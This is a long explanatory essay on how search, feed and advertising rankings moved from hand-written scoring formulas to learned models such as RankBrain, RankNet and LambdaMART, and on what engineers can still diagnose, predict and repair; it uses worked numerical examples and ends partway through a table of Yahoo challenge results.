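# From hand-tuned rules to learned models in search, feeds and advertising, and what engineers still understand

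## How a ranking is computed, and what it means to understand one

A ranking system is software that scores each item in a large collection, sorts the items by score and shows a person the top few. Search engines rank web pages this way, social networks rank posts and videos, and advertising systems rank the advertisements competing for a space on the screen. Between about 2005 and 2026, the companies that run the largest of these systems moved, at very different speeds, from scoring formulas written by their engineers to models that a computer fits to data. Someone who writes a formula can usually say what each term is for, but nobody writes the terms of a large fitted model, so the companies may have lost some of their understanding of their own products, or ended up with a different kind of understanding.

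A *signal* is a number that the system computes about a query, an item or a user and uses to rank items, such as how many other pages link to a page. Machine-learning engineers more often call it a *feature*. The *ranking function* turns the signals into one score per item. It is *hand-crafted* if engineers choose its form and can inspect and change it, even if a computer fits some of the constants. In a *learned model*, an optimisation procedure sets the parameters from example data.

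### The stages of a ranking

No large system applies its best ranking function to everything it holds, because that would take far too long. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president responsible for search quality, gave the figures for web search when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). The web has trillions of pages, and Google keeps an index of hundreds of billions. A typical query might match millions of those, so a retrieval step fetches tens of thousands. Lightweight scoring cuts these to several hundred, which the best scoring functions rank in detail, and the user sees about ten.

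Feeds work in much the same way. A Google course for developers describes how YouTube's candidate generator reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands before a more precise model picks about ten. A re-ranking step then adjusts the list, for example by removing videos the user has explicitly disliked or raising fresher ones.

Ranking happens in stages, so a page can be missing from the results because Google never indexed it, retrieval didn't select it, or it scored too low in either the quick scoring or the careful scoring that follows. An engineer who understands the careful scoring function perfectly may still not know why a given page is missing.

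### Three pages, ranked twice

Suppose someone searches for "laptop reviews" and three pages reach the careful stage. The system has three signals, each either 1 or 0. *Match* is 1 if the query words are in the page's title, *links* is 1 if many other sites link to the page, and *freshness* is 1 if the page appeared within the past year. Page A is a well-known buying guide from some years ago. Page B is a new review on a little-known site. Page C is the front page of an electronics magazine, which is popular and up to date but doesn't have the query words in its title.

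An engineer decides that words matter most and freshness least, and writes:

score = 3 × match + 2 × links + 1 × freshness

Page A scores 5, page B scores 4 and page C scores 3. Both A and B match the query, so the greater weight on links than on freshness fully explains A's lead over B.

The alternative is to fit the weights. Stanford NLP's *A simple example of machine learned scoring*, part of a textbook on information retrieval, does this with two signals: people judge query-and-page pairs as relevant or nonrelevant, and a procedure finds the weights that bring the score close to 1 for the relevant pairs and close to 0 for the rest. Logistic regression is a standard way to do it. It adds up the weighted signals and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of relevance, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Say that people have judged twenty pages for queries of this sort:

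| Signals present | Pages judged | Relevant | Odds of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Match only | 5 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Links only | 5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Freshness only | 5 | 3 | 3 to 2 |

The model has four numbers to set and the data have four rows, so the best fit reproduces the rows exactly. With real data an exact fit is not possible, and a computer finds the best compromise by making many small adjustments. In this example, the constant is −1.39, and the weights are 2.77 for match, 0.98 for links and 1.79 for freshness. This means a page starts with odds of 1 to 4, which are multiplied by 16 for a match, by about 2.7 for links and by 6 for freshness.

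| Page | Match | Links | Freshness | Engineer's score | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.91 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 |

Page B now comes first. An engineer can still see that this is because freshness has a larger weight than links, but nobody chose that weight, and to learn why it is so large she has to go back to the judgments. If one judge changed the verdict on one fresh-only page from relevant to nonrelevant, the multiplier for freshness would fall from 6 to about 2.7, and A and B would tie. A single verdict has this much effect because twenty examples is very few. None of the twenty pages had two signals at once, so the judgments don't show how signals combine. Logistic regression assumes that their multipliers are multiplied together, and the engineer made that assumption when she picked the method.

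Fitting is still attractive because it reduces hand tuning. Stanford NLP's *Result ranking by machine learning*, from the same textbook, notes that skilled people can write very good ranking functions, but that hand tuning is hard and they must repeat it for each new collection and class of users. Fitted models of this simple type can also be checked. Zinkevich explains in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, that the average prediction over all training pages with a given yes-or-no signal should roughly equal the share of those pages that were relevant. If the two diverge in production, something has probably broken.

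### What changes when the model grows

Even a very large linear model can be partly read this way. Zinkevich's rule of thumb is that the number of weights a linear model can support grows with the data: about a dozen weights for a thousand examples, perhaps a hundred thousand weights for ten million examples, and some ten million weights for billions of examples. One of those weights might belong to a signal that is 1 only if the word "pony" occurs in both the query and the page. No one will read ten million weights, but each score is still a sum, and an engineer can list its largest terms.

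The form of the function matters more. In a neural network, signals pass through layers of intermediate quantities, each with a bend in it. Take a network with a single such quantity:

score = 3 × match + 4 × max(0, match + freshness − 1)

Freshness adds 4 points to the score of a page that matches the query and nothing to the score of one that doesn't, so its effect is no longer a single number. In a network with millions of parameters, that effect can depend on everything else about the page and the query.

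Many of the inputs to such networks are also learned. Networks operate on numbers, so their builders convert each word, user or item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers placed so that similar things lie close together. In Nayak's example, "dolphin" and "porpoise" get nearly the same position in a space of perhaps 128 or 256 dimensions, with "SeaWorld" fairly close and "Paris" far away. Training sets these positions based on which words occur together in a large body of text; people could not fill them in by hand. A system can then give a query and a page embeddings in the same space and score the pair by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. With two dimensions, a query at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 against a page at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.18 against a page at (0.1, 0.9). This arithmetic is as simple as the engineer's formula, but the individual entries of an embedding usually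 have no name, unlike an input such as "links", which refers to something in the world.

Zinkevich recommends leaving learned features out of a first model because training a deep model is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and separate runs can produce different solutions. If results shift after engineers change something, they may be unable to tell whether the change or random variation in training caused the shift.

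### Labels, objectives and experiments

The judgments in the example are *labels*, the right answers in the training data. Some come from paid raters. Nayak said Google has about 16,000 of them, who follow a public 160-page guideline, and that Google combines their ratings into a quality score between 0 and 100. To illustrate the scale, he said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. He also testified that Google trains several of its learned models on rater scores and search logs, so the judgments affect ranking through the models' parameters. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* states that ratings do not directly affect ranking, which is presumably true of the particular page a rater looks at.

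Other labels come from users' behaviour, recording whether they clicked. Clicks are easy to collect in enormous numbers, but they need careful handling. People click on lurid headlines, and Nayak said that small improvements in page quality tend to go with slightly *worse* results on click measures. People also click on whatever is at the top. In the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes from the same antitrust case, he recalls an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and the signal would still keep it first. A Google engineer then built a version that took position into account. Zinkevich describes a general remedy in which engineers include position as a signal during training,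 so that the model attributes some of the clicks to it, and then give every item the same position when scoring.

Labels affect training only through the *objective*, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. For logistic regression this is usually the log loss. A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the page is relevant and 1.61 if it isn't, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. Companies also care about many things that no such number captures, such as whether users are satisfied. Zinkevich advises training on something simple and observable, such as a click or a download, and leaving satisfaction and the health of the company to human judgment.

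This is why companies test a new model on people before they adopt it. In an *A/B test*, they give random groups of users different versions of the system and compare the outcomes. Google says it usually starts with 0.1 percent of people. It reports 16,871 of these live experiments on Search in 2023, along with 719,326 tests with raters and 4,781 launches. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups comes from either the change or chance, and the larger the groups, the less likely chance is to produce a difference of a given size. If 3.0 percent of users click in one group and 3.1 percent in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance with 100,000 people in each group, but that would be very unlikely with a million.

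Zinkevich uses an invented engineer, Alice, to show how a change can improve a model's objective but have bad results in a live experiment. She adds a signal, the log loss drops, and people in the live test install more apps. Then someone at the launch meeting notices that daily active users have fallen by 5 percent, and the team does not launch. The team can see from the experiment that the change had these effects, but not why.

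### Three tests of understanding

"Understanding" is a loose word, and philosophers have written at length about what makes a computer system opaque. Three practical tests are mostly enough for comparing companies.

*Diagnosis* means explaining why a result ranked where it did. In the 2025 call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugger. The debugger showed how the system had expanded the query ("umass" became "University of Massachusetts"), then listed the ten results with each one's total score and its score on every top-level signal. It could also set any two results side by side and show where their scores differed, as in the comparison of pages A and B.

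*Prediction* means saying beforehand what a change will do. The engineer can work out with pencil and paper that raising the weight on links in her formula from 2 to 4 will move page C above page B. For larger systems, Zinkevich suggests running the old and new versions on a sample of queries and measuring how far the results differ before any user sees the new version. This reliably shows how the ranking will change, but somebody has to build the new version first, and it doesn't show how users will respond.

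*Repair* means fixing a fault without causing others. Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that someone shopping for a laptop wants this year's reviews, while the best turkey recipe may well be ten years old. An engineer who raises the weight on freshness to remove outdated laptop reviews will make recipe results worse, even if she understands the formula completely. A proper repair makes the weight depend on the type of query. In a learned model, the obvious repair may not work. Zinkevich gives the example of gag apps that appear when people search an app store for "free games". Engineers can add a signal that marks gag apps, but if the objective is installs and people do install them, the signal will not have the intended effect, because the fault is in the objective.

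A team can pass one of these tests and fail another. With good experiments, it may predict the effect of a change on clicks quite well but be unable to explain why any particular page ranks where it does. The turkey recipe is the reverse case, because diagnosis is trivial but repair still takes some thought.

### Understanding a part and understanding the whole

Understanding of a ranking system also differs from person to person. Hyung-Jin Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before lawyers and an expert witness interviewed him for the antitrust case, and he had spent many years working on one of Google's main click signals. Yet the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) notes that he did not know much about the details of eDeepRank, a newer component that uses a language model. This is to be expected, since Nayak spoke of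 several hundred signals, and no one person will have built or studied them all. A company's understanding is spread across its staff, their documents and their tools, and it can shrink even when the software stays the same. Zinkevich tells teams to record who maintains each group of features, and to make sure someone else has that knowledge before the maintainer leaves.

A company can have people who understand each part of a system and still not understand the whole. Zinkevich reports that Google's app store once relied on a stale data table for six months. Learned systems adjust to stale data and get worse only gradually, so the problem is easy to miss. When the team refreshed the table, that alone raised the install rate by 2 percent.

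## Google Search to 2015: ranking functions written by hand

In 2008 Google had a learned ranking model that did about as well as its hand-written formula, but it still used the formula for the results it showed users. Anand Rajaraman, an entrepreneur who taught at Stanford University, made this public that May in a post on his blog, Datawocky, titled "Are Machine-Learned Models Prone to Catastrophic Errors?" In it he reported what Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had told him when he asked how the company ranked pages. Rajaraman had personal and business ties to a number of people at Google, as ArnoldIT's *Keeping Google AI in Touch with Reality* (2008) pointed out. Another blog post from that month, *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008), quotes the main passages of his post.

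Google found the pages that contained the user's keywords, then ranked them with a fast formula that combined about 200 signals. Rajaraman thought this was an ideal problem for machine learning, since 200 signals is a manageable number and Google had plenty of training data from its users and paid raters. Google had tried it, and Norvig told him that the best learned model was by then as good as the hand-tuned formula on Google's own quality metrics, and sometimes better. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), Google ran the model in parallel with the formula but did not fully trust it.

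Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the experts who had created the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The other was the search team's worry that a learned model would be more likely than a hand-written formula to make catastrophic errors on searches very different from its training data.

Google did not apply this caution everywhere. Its advertising side relied heavily on learned predictions of clicks, and a year later Norvig himself argued for learning from very large bodies of data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) wrote that memorization is a good policy in speech recognition and machine translation if there is a lot of training data.

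The contrast between advertising and search puzzled people outside Google for years. Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker* cites a Quora question about it for the claim that Google still ranked search results with a hand-built model in 2011. The article's list of considerations suggests a partial explanation. Clicks are an unreliable guide to the quality of search results, so a search engine has no obvious quantity to optimize, whereas in advertising a click is close to what the company wants to predict. A poor choice of objective also does less harm to a hand-built score, because engineers also use reason and intuition to construct it.

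### Nayak's account

Pandu Nayak testified in the US District Court for the District of Columbia in October 2023 that Google Search used little machine learning from 2004 to 2014 because of a "deeply philosophical position" that its engineers must understand in detail how their systems work. They wrote ranking functions by hand and knew their properties. When something went wrong, they could trace the failure to its cause and fix it. Over time they let a procedure learn some of the parameters. The functions still count as hand-crafted, and Nayak said the systems stayed understandable.

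Rajaraman reported a fear of catastrophic errors, which concerns how badly a system will fail, but Nayak's reason concerned what engineers can do after a failure. He said things "reliably" went wrong, and that was why the engineers wanted to understand them. He didn't claim that hand-written functions failed less often.

Each account has weaknesses. Rajaraman wrote at the time, but he was reporting what Norvig thought the search team believed. Nayak had worked at Google since 2004 and testified under oath, but he was looking back over many years as a defence witness. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Google was arguing at the trial that its investment in people and technology, rather than its data, made its search engine better. A history of careful engineers helps that argument. Still, Google gave much the same reason before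 the trial. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning* recalls that in 2017 the company did not want to add machine learning where it could then no longer debug problems.

The Justice Department argued that Google held back generative AI, which writes answers for the user, to protect its monopoly in search. That motive can't explain why Google preferred a hand-written formula to a learned model in 2008, since the model would have produced the same kind of results page.

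### Were the experts right to be confident?

In the only comparison Rajaraman reports, the learned model had already matched the engineers' hand-written formula. Research on expert judgment also gives some reason to doubt that the engineers could do better. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* summarizes studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules, and finds no known case in which the clinicians reliably did better. Even clinicians who could see the statistical result did worse than the rule, apparently because they trusted their own judgment too much.

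The parallel is not exact, though, because those clinicians judged one case at a time, while Google's engineers wrote a rule and applied it to every query. Much of the advantage of a rule may come from its consistency, which the engineers already had. They lacked only a way to choose the weights automatically.

Nayak said that the hand-written approach had held Google "in very good stead for many years". Google's success in those years is weak evidence for this, because a search engine can be better for reasons unrelated to its ranking formula. In the same testimony, he described a meaningful gap between Google's index and that of Microsoft's Bing, and said the gap was wider for rare queries than for popular ones.

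### Did hand-written functions fail more gently?

The fear of catastrophic errors has a sound basis in statistics. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe *covariate shift*, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same but the mix of inputs changes. Most models only approximate that relation, and they do it best on inputs like those in their training data, so their approximation can be poor when the mix changes.

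Suppose a model scores pages by how often the query word appears on them. In the examples rated for relevance, the word appears at most five times on any page, and each appearance adds about 10 points of relevance. A straight line fitted to these examples scores a page at 10 × count. If a spammer then publishes a page that repeats the word 200 times, the model gives it 2,000 points. An engineer familiar with spam would have written 10 × min(count, 5), which would give the same page 50.

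The cap protects the results here, and it has little to do with who set the weight. An engineer can put the same cap on a fitted model. A decision tree fitted to the same pages levels off even without a cap, because it gives every page above its highest threshold the same value. An engineer who doesn't think of spam will write 10 × count with no cap. People who write formulas tend to know things that are missing from the examples, which is an advantage, but they can also use that knowledge to constrain a learned model.

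In 2015 Google said it had never before seen 15 percent of the queries it received each day (Clark, 2015, *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*). Even so, a model of the kind Norvig described works on signals, and a new query can produce ordinary values for all 200 of them. Deliberate manipulation is probably the greater danger. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's ranking for many years, gave a talk about "Adversarial Information Retrieval", *Challenges in Running a Commercial Search Engine*, whose abstract links the problem to the billions of dollars of commerce that search engines guide. Website owners have every reason to look for combinations of signals that the training data never contained.

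Google's quality metrics were averages, so the learned model could match the formula on them and still be more dangerous. If a model scores 80 out of 100 on all but one of 10,000 queries and 0 on the remaining one, that failure lowers its average by only 0.008 points. An improvement of 0.01 points on each of the other queries would more than offset the loss.

Learned models do have hidden faults of this kind. *Beat the Machine* describes experiments that paid people to find cases a predictive model got wrong, with larger payments for larger errors. The participants found more errors than the usual methods did, and many more in which the model was confident. However, the experiments didn't test a hand-written formula, so they don't show that one would have done better.

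The harm a bad search result can do also matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts web search among the best uses of machine learning, because fresh data keep updating the model and no single decision carries high stakes. The stakes do seem low for most queries, where a user who gets a useless page will search again, but less so when the user is ill or suicidal.

The search team's worry was therefore reasonable, but no public test shows that Google's hand-written functions failed less severely than learned models. Bing, another large search engine, had ranked its results with learned models since at least 2009, so Microsoft evidently accepted the risk.

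### How long does a formula stay readable?

Nayak's argument is easier to defend, since it requires only that engineers can trace and fix a failure more easily in a function they wrote than in a learned model. People who have worked with both kinds of system tend to agree. According to the comparison in Towards Data Science, an engineer can adjust a hand-built score and get the correction to users very quickly, whereas a learned model usually needs better data, new features or retraining. For this reason, most search engines with a learned ranker keep some manual controls, such as blacklists, for the worst mistakes.

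The advantage shrinks as the formula grows. The same article warns that even a good engineer may need months to absorb the intuitions others built into a complicated hand-tuned model, and that this problem gets worse as the model ages. In *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?*, Dandekar draws on his years as an engineer and manager on Bing from 2007 to 2013. He writes that a simple rule of thumb is easier to understand and maintain than a learned system, but that a well-designed learned system is less complex than a complicated set of rules. He expects a search engine's complexity to rise slowly as engineers add rules, drop suddenly when they replace some of the rules with a learned component, then rise again.

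If he is right, a hand-written function with 200 signals may be readable mainly to people who have worked on it for years. Google had such people, including Singhal, who rewrote the founders' original ranking algorithm after joining in 2000, according to MarTech's *What’s Next, As Google’s Head Of Search Leaves* by Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search for nearly twenty years. But understanding then depends on particular staff as well as on the form of the function.

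### Tuning by hand as a slow kind of fitting

One reader of *Machines versus humans at Google* thought the contrast was mistaken. The reader commented that Google's formula is a learned model, because people teach the computer what they know and it does the rest. A stronger version of this objection is that engineers who repeatedly adjust a formula and keep whatever raises the rater scores are doing what a fitting procedure does, only more slowly.

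In 2008, Google's raters scored the results that different ranking algorithms gave for randomly selected queries, and these ratings drove the evolution of the algorithms (Tunkelang, 2008, *How Google Measures Search Quality*). *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008) describes a team of statisticians and engineers who worked only on evaluation, and Search Engine Land's *The Human Side To Google* mentions an estimate of more than 10,000 raters. Google later described the traditional method of setting weights when it explained a system that weighs things like redirects and internal links. According to the transcript that Search Engine Roundtable published, engineers make up the weights, check whether the results are any good, and adjust the numbers if they aren't.

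The laptop example from the previous section shows that hand tuning can produce the same ranking as a learned model. The engineer's formula was 3 × match + 2 × links + 1 × freshness. The raters had judged five pages with only the links signal, two of them relevant, and five with only freshness, three of them relevant. Pairing each links-only page with each freshness-only page gives 25 pairs, and in 13 of these exactly one page is relevant. The formula ranks the links-only page higher, which is right in 4 of the 13. If the engineer raises the weight on freshness to 2.5, the formula ranks the freshness-only page higher, which is right in the other 9. With this change, page B scores 5.5, page A scores 5 and page C scores 4.5, which is the same order that logistic regression gave.

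After some years of tuning, a constant in a hand-written ranking function may have its value mostly because evaluation scores went up when somebody changed it. An engineer can say what the constant does and when it changed, but may not be able to say why 2.5 is better than 2.

Tuning a formula by hand and training a model can leave engineers with different levels of understanding, partly because people make changes slowly. Even in 2023 Google launched only a few thousand changes to Search, while training a large model can involve millions of small adjustments to its parameters. Each manual change is big enough for people to propose, justify and debate, and reviewers can reject one that improves the score for a bad reason. A formula that changes so few times also has fewer chances to fit accidents in the judged examples, which lends some support to the search team's hope that it would fail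 less severely.

Slow tuning also optimizes less aggressively for whatever measure engineers use as a substitute for user satisfaction. Craswell and Radlinski note in *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that once learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of measure strongly affects what kind of results users get. Engineers who tune by hand may stop well before the measure and user satisfaction diverge.

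### RankBrain

Google's policy changed in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that scored how relevant a page was to a query. A team that began with about five engineers developed it over about a year. Singhal approved it for all of Google Search early in 2015, and the public learned of it that October, when Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google, described it to Clark. By then it was handling a "very large fraction" of queries, and Corrado called it the third most important of the hundreds of ranking signals. He said the other signals came from the insights of people in information retrieval, with "no learning". This was a slight exaggeration if, as Nayak testified, Google had already fitted some of the parameters.

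RankBrain took the text of the query and the text of the page, both represented as numbers, and produced a relevance score. It was useful because it generalized to new queries. If it had learned that a page was relevant to "cheap laptop", it would give the page a similar score the first time someone typed "inexpensive laptop", because the two queries have embeddings that lie close together. Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that RankBrain treated text as a bag of words, ignoring their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" were equivalent.

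Outsiders had little information about RankBrain at first. Sullivan complained in MarTech that Google had given only two or three examples and that the announcement could feel like a public relations exercise. He guessed that RankBrain translated unusual queries into common ones and had little to do with judging pages. Later statements from Google suggest that it did help rank pages. In a 2016 interview that Search Engine Roundtable transcribed, Gary Illyes of Google said that RankBrain produced a multiplier for results that the core algorithm had already ranked. In a 2019 remark that Search Engine Journal quotes, he added that it used historical search data to predict what a user would most likely click on for a query nobody had entered before.

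A multiplier leaves the hand-written function in place. If the core algorithm gives one page 55 points and another 50, and RankBrain's multipliers are 1.0 and 1.2, the second page ranks higher, with 60 points to 55. An engineer can see that RankBrain changed the order, and can limit its influence by capping the multiplier. But to find out why the multiplier was 1.2, she would have to look inside a neural network, where no single weight accounts for the value.

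### Seventy percent against eighty

Google compared RankBrain with its own search engineers by asking the engineers to look at some pages and guess which one Google's search technology would rank first. The engineers were right 70 percent of the time and RankBrain was right 80 percent of the time.

The right answer in the test was whichever page Google's search engine put first, whether or not it was the best page for the user. In 30 percent of cases, the engineers failed to predict the output of a system that their own company had largely written by hand. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* took the result to mean that RankBrain was better than people at ranking web pages, which the test didn't measure.

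Knowing the properties of a hand-written ranking function, as Nayak described it, evidently didn't let engineers predict its results by eye. This isn't surprising, because they were looking at pages, while the function combined hundreds of signals. They would presumably have done much better with the signal values, which are available when engineers trace failures, the task Nayak said they cared about. Clark doesn't report how many pages the engineers had to choose from. If there were only two, random guessing would have been right half the time, and 70 percent would be a modest score.

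There is better evidence of RankBrain's value to users. Corrado said experiments showed that turning it off would do as much damage as forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia. Nayak called it the biggest single improvement in search quality he could remember, at least up to that time. All of Wikipedia is worth about half a point on Google's rater-based quality score, so if Corrado's comparison carries over to that score, RankBrain added no more than about half a point. Google was by then improving a mature product in very small steps, so even a gain of that size from a learned component was unusually large.

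### The change of leadership in 2016

In February 2016 Singhal announced that he would leave Google at the end of the month, after 15 years. John Giannandrea, who ran Google's machine learning and AI work, succeeded him. Fortune (2016) saw the appointment as a sign of Google's growing emphasis on AI, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Search boss Amit Singhal retires, to be replaced by AI chief* (2016) reported that Google would merge its AI research with its search business. Google told Reuters that machine intelligence was "crucial" to its vision for search.

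Some coverage went further and cast Singhal as an obstacle. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that he had hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it was unpredictable and opaque, but it named no source at Google. The expert it quoted on the opacity of deep learning, Chris Nicholson, ran a start-up called Skymind. The claim is plausible, since Singhal led ranking for most of the years when, by Nayak's account, the engineers insisted on functions they could understand. These reports contain no documentary evidence that his hesitation had anything to do with his departure. In his farewell note, he wrote that search was "stronger than ever" and that the leaders taking over already ran it day to day.

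Singhal had approved RankBrain about a year before he left, which is further evidence against the simple explanation that new management brought in machine learning. Sullivan also credits him with overseeing Hummingbird, a 2013 rewrite of the search engine that made it easier to add new kinds of signal.

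## Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex: learning the ranking from judged examples

Microsoft was already using a computer to fit its ranking function when it set out to improve its web search in 2004. Chris Burges recalls in *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective on ten years of work, that the function was a linear model, which adds up weighted signals, and that training it took several days on a cluster of machines. Microsoft later replaced it with a neural network and then with large collections of decision trees. Yahoo and the Russian search engine Yandex also came to use trees. Google's engineers, meanwhile, were still unwilling to let a learned model rank their results.

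### RankNet: learning from pairs

The logistic regression in the laptop example predicts relevance one page at a time. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained on pairs of pages instead. A search engine only needs the right order, and adding 10 to every page's score would leave the order as it was. Their model, RankNet, is a neural network that turns the signals of one page into a score. For two pages i and j that answer the same query, the difference between the scores gives the probability that i should rank above j:

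P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the curve from logistic regression, with the score difference in place of the total z. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

If human judges graded page i higher than page j, the loss for the pair is −log P. The loss is 0.31 if page i leads by 1, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if page i trails by 1. For large errors it grows only in proportion to the gap, so a few wrong judgments have limited effect. Training changes the network's weights to raise page i's score and lower page j's. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, and 1 − P is 0.73 when page i trails by 1 and 0.27 when it leads by 1.

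Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on data from a commercial search engine, with 17,004 queries, up to 1,000 pages per query and 569 signals per page. A network with an intermediate layer of ten units, and about 5,700 parameters, scored 0.488 on a quality measure where 1 is perfect. A RankNet without the intermediate layer, which is a weighted sum of the signals, scored 0.477, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best earlier method in the test, also linear, scored 0.460. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the new objective, and an engineer could have gained that much while keeping a function she could read term by term. Results on the training data suggested that more examples would improve the network but not the linear version.

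### A quality measure with no slope

The measure in that test was *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list. Judges grade each page from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). A page with grade g earns a gain of 2^g − 1, so the five grades are worth 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. Each gain is divided by log₂(1 + position), which is 1 in first place, 1.58 in second and 2 in third, so pages further down count for less. The DCG is the sum of these discounted gains up to some cutoff, such as the tenth result. NDCG is the DCG divided by the highest DCG that any ordering of the pages could reach, so it lies between 0 and 1.

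The engineer's scores for the three laptop pages, 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, rank them in the order A, B, C. If a judge grades the old buying guide A as fair (1), the new review B as excellent (3) and the magazine's front page C as bad (0), the DCG of this order is 1/1 + 7/1.58 + 0/2 = 5.42. The best order, B, A, C, has a DCG of 7.63, so the NDCG is 5.42/7.63 = 0.71.

If B's score rises slowly from 4, NDCG stays the same until the score passes 5, when B overtakes A and NDCG jumps to 1. Gradient-based training uses the slope of the measure to find which small changes in the scores would improve it, but here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

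RankNet avoids the problem by working on pairs, but getting more pairs right can make the top of the list worse. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a list with 13 pairs in the wrong order. If the relevant page at the top drops three places and another relevant page far down the list rises five, only 11 pairs are wrong, but the list is worse for users. If the two pages began in places 1 and 15 and no other page was relevant, NDCG over the whole list would fall from 0.77 to 0.44.

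### LambdaRank: weighting each pair

Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, found a way round this in 2006. Training a neural network never uses the value of the objective, only its slope, so they wrote down the slopes they wanted. Their method, LambdaRank, sorts the pages by their current scores. For each pair of pages with different grades, it multiplies the RankNet push by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. For the laptop pages, this gives:

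| Pair, better page first | Score lead of better page | RankNet push | Change in NDCG from a swap | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −1 | 0.731 | 0.290 | 0.212 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.269 | 0.120 | 0.032 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.119 | 0.066 | 0.008 |

Each pair pushes the better page up and the other page down by the same amount. Under LambdaRank, the pushes total 0.212 + 0.032 = +0.244 for page B, −0.212 + 0.008 = −0.204 for page A, and −0.040 for page C. The mistake at the top of the list accounts for 84 percent of all the pushing under LambdaRank, compared with 65 percent under RankNet.

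Burges and colleagues chose this rule partly by trial and error. They wrote ten candidates, tried them on web search data and kept the one that worked best. Slopes written down in this way may not be the slopes of any objective. A matching objective exists only if the effect of A's score on the push on B always equals the effect of B's score on the push on A. Burges could write one down for any fixed order of the pages, but the general case is complicated because the order changes as the scores change.

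He and his colleagues could follow every step of the calculation, but they needed experiments to confirm that the method maximizes NDCG. They moved a trained model's weights slightly in random directions and measured NDCG over many queries, so that its small jumps approximated a smooth curve. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99 percent confident that it rises in at most 1 percent of all directions.

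### LambdaMART: from a network to trees

Microsoft's third ranker, LambdaMART, applied the same pushes to decision trees. MART stands for "multiple additive regression trees". A regression tree splits pages into groups, or leaves, by yes-or-no conditions on their signals, and gives each leaf a number. The training program tries every signal and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error. In *gradient boosting*, each new tree fits the errors left by the trees before it, and a page's score is the sum of its numbers from all the trees. LambdaMART fits each tree to the pushes instead of those errors.

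LambdaMART can start from the scores of an existing ranker, which here are the engineer's 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The first tree has to predict +0.244 for B, −0.204 for A and −0.040 for C. If the tree may split only once, links is the best signal to split on, because B, which needs to rise, is the only page without many links. LambdaMART then divides the total push in each leaf by a measure of how quickly that push changes with the scores. This gives +3.03 for pages without many links and −2.59 for pages with many. The program adds only a fraction of these values, here one tenth, to avoid fitting accidents in the data. B rises to 4.30, A falls to 4.74 and C falls to 2.74. The program then recomputes the pushes and fits another tree, and after the third tree B is ahead of A.

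Trees suited web search for practical reasons. Burges writes in *Machine Learning for Industry* that Bing computed several thousand features for each candidate page, and that trees handle features on very different scales more naturally than neural networks do. A team under Ofer Dekel at Microsoft also made trees about a hundred times faster to train than the neural networks, so engineers could use more data and try more ideas. Burges came to think this speed mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as long as the model was flexible enough.

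### Yahoo's test of 2010

The standard academic test sets for such methods were small, and results on them could mislead. One method improved NDCG by 15.8 percent over a simple alternative on a public collection, but did no better than the alternative on a company's own web data. In March 2010, Yahoo therefore released data that it used to train its search engine and ran a three-month competition, which let outsiders compare methods at a realistic scale. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes 36,251 queries and 883,000 pages, which professional editors had graded from bad to perfect. The data came from two countries and had 700 features in total.

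Yahoo published the feature values but withheld the feature names, queries and page addresses so that rivals could not copy its work. Teams in the competition therefore built their rankers without knowing what the features meant. A team could do very well without knowing why a page with a high value on, say, feature 212 was a good result.

Of the 1,055 teams that registered, 363 submitted rankings in the main track. The organisers scored them by *expected reciprocal rank*, or ERR, which assumes that a user reads down the list and stops at the first page that satisfies them. The probability that a page satisfies the user depends on its grade, from 15/16 for perfect and 7/16 for excellent down to 0 for bad. ERR is the average of 1 divided by the position where the user stops, counting zero if no page satisfies them.

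| Ranker | ERR on the test queries |
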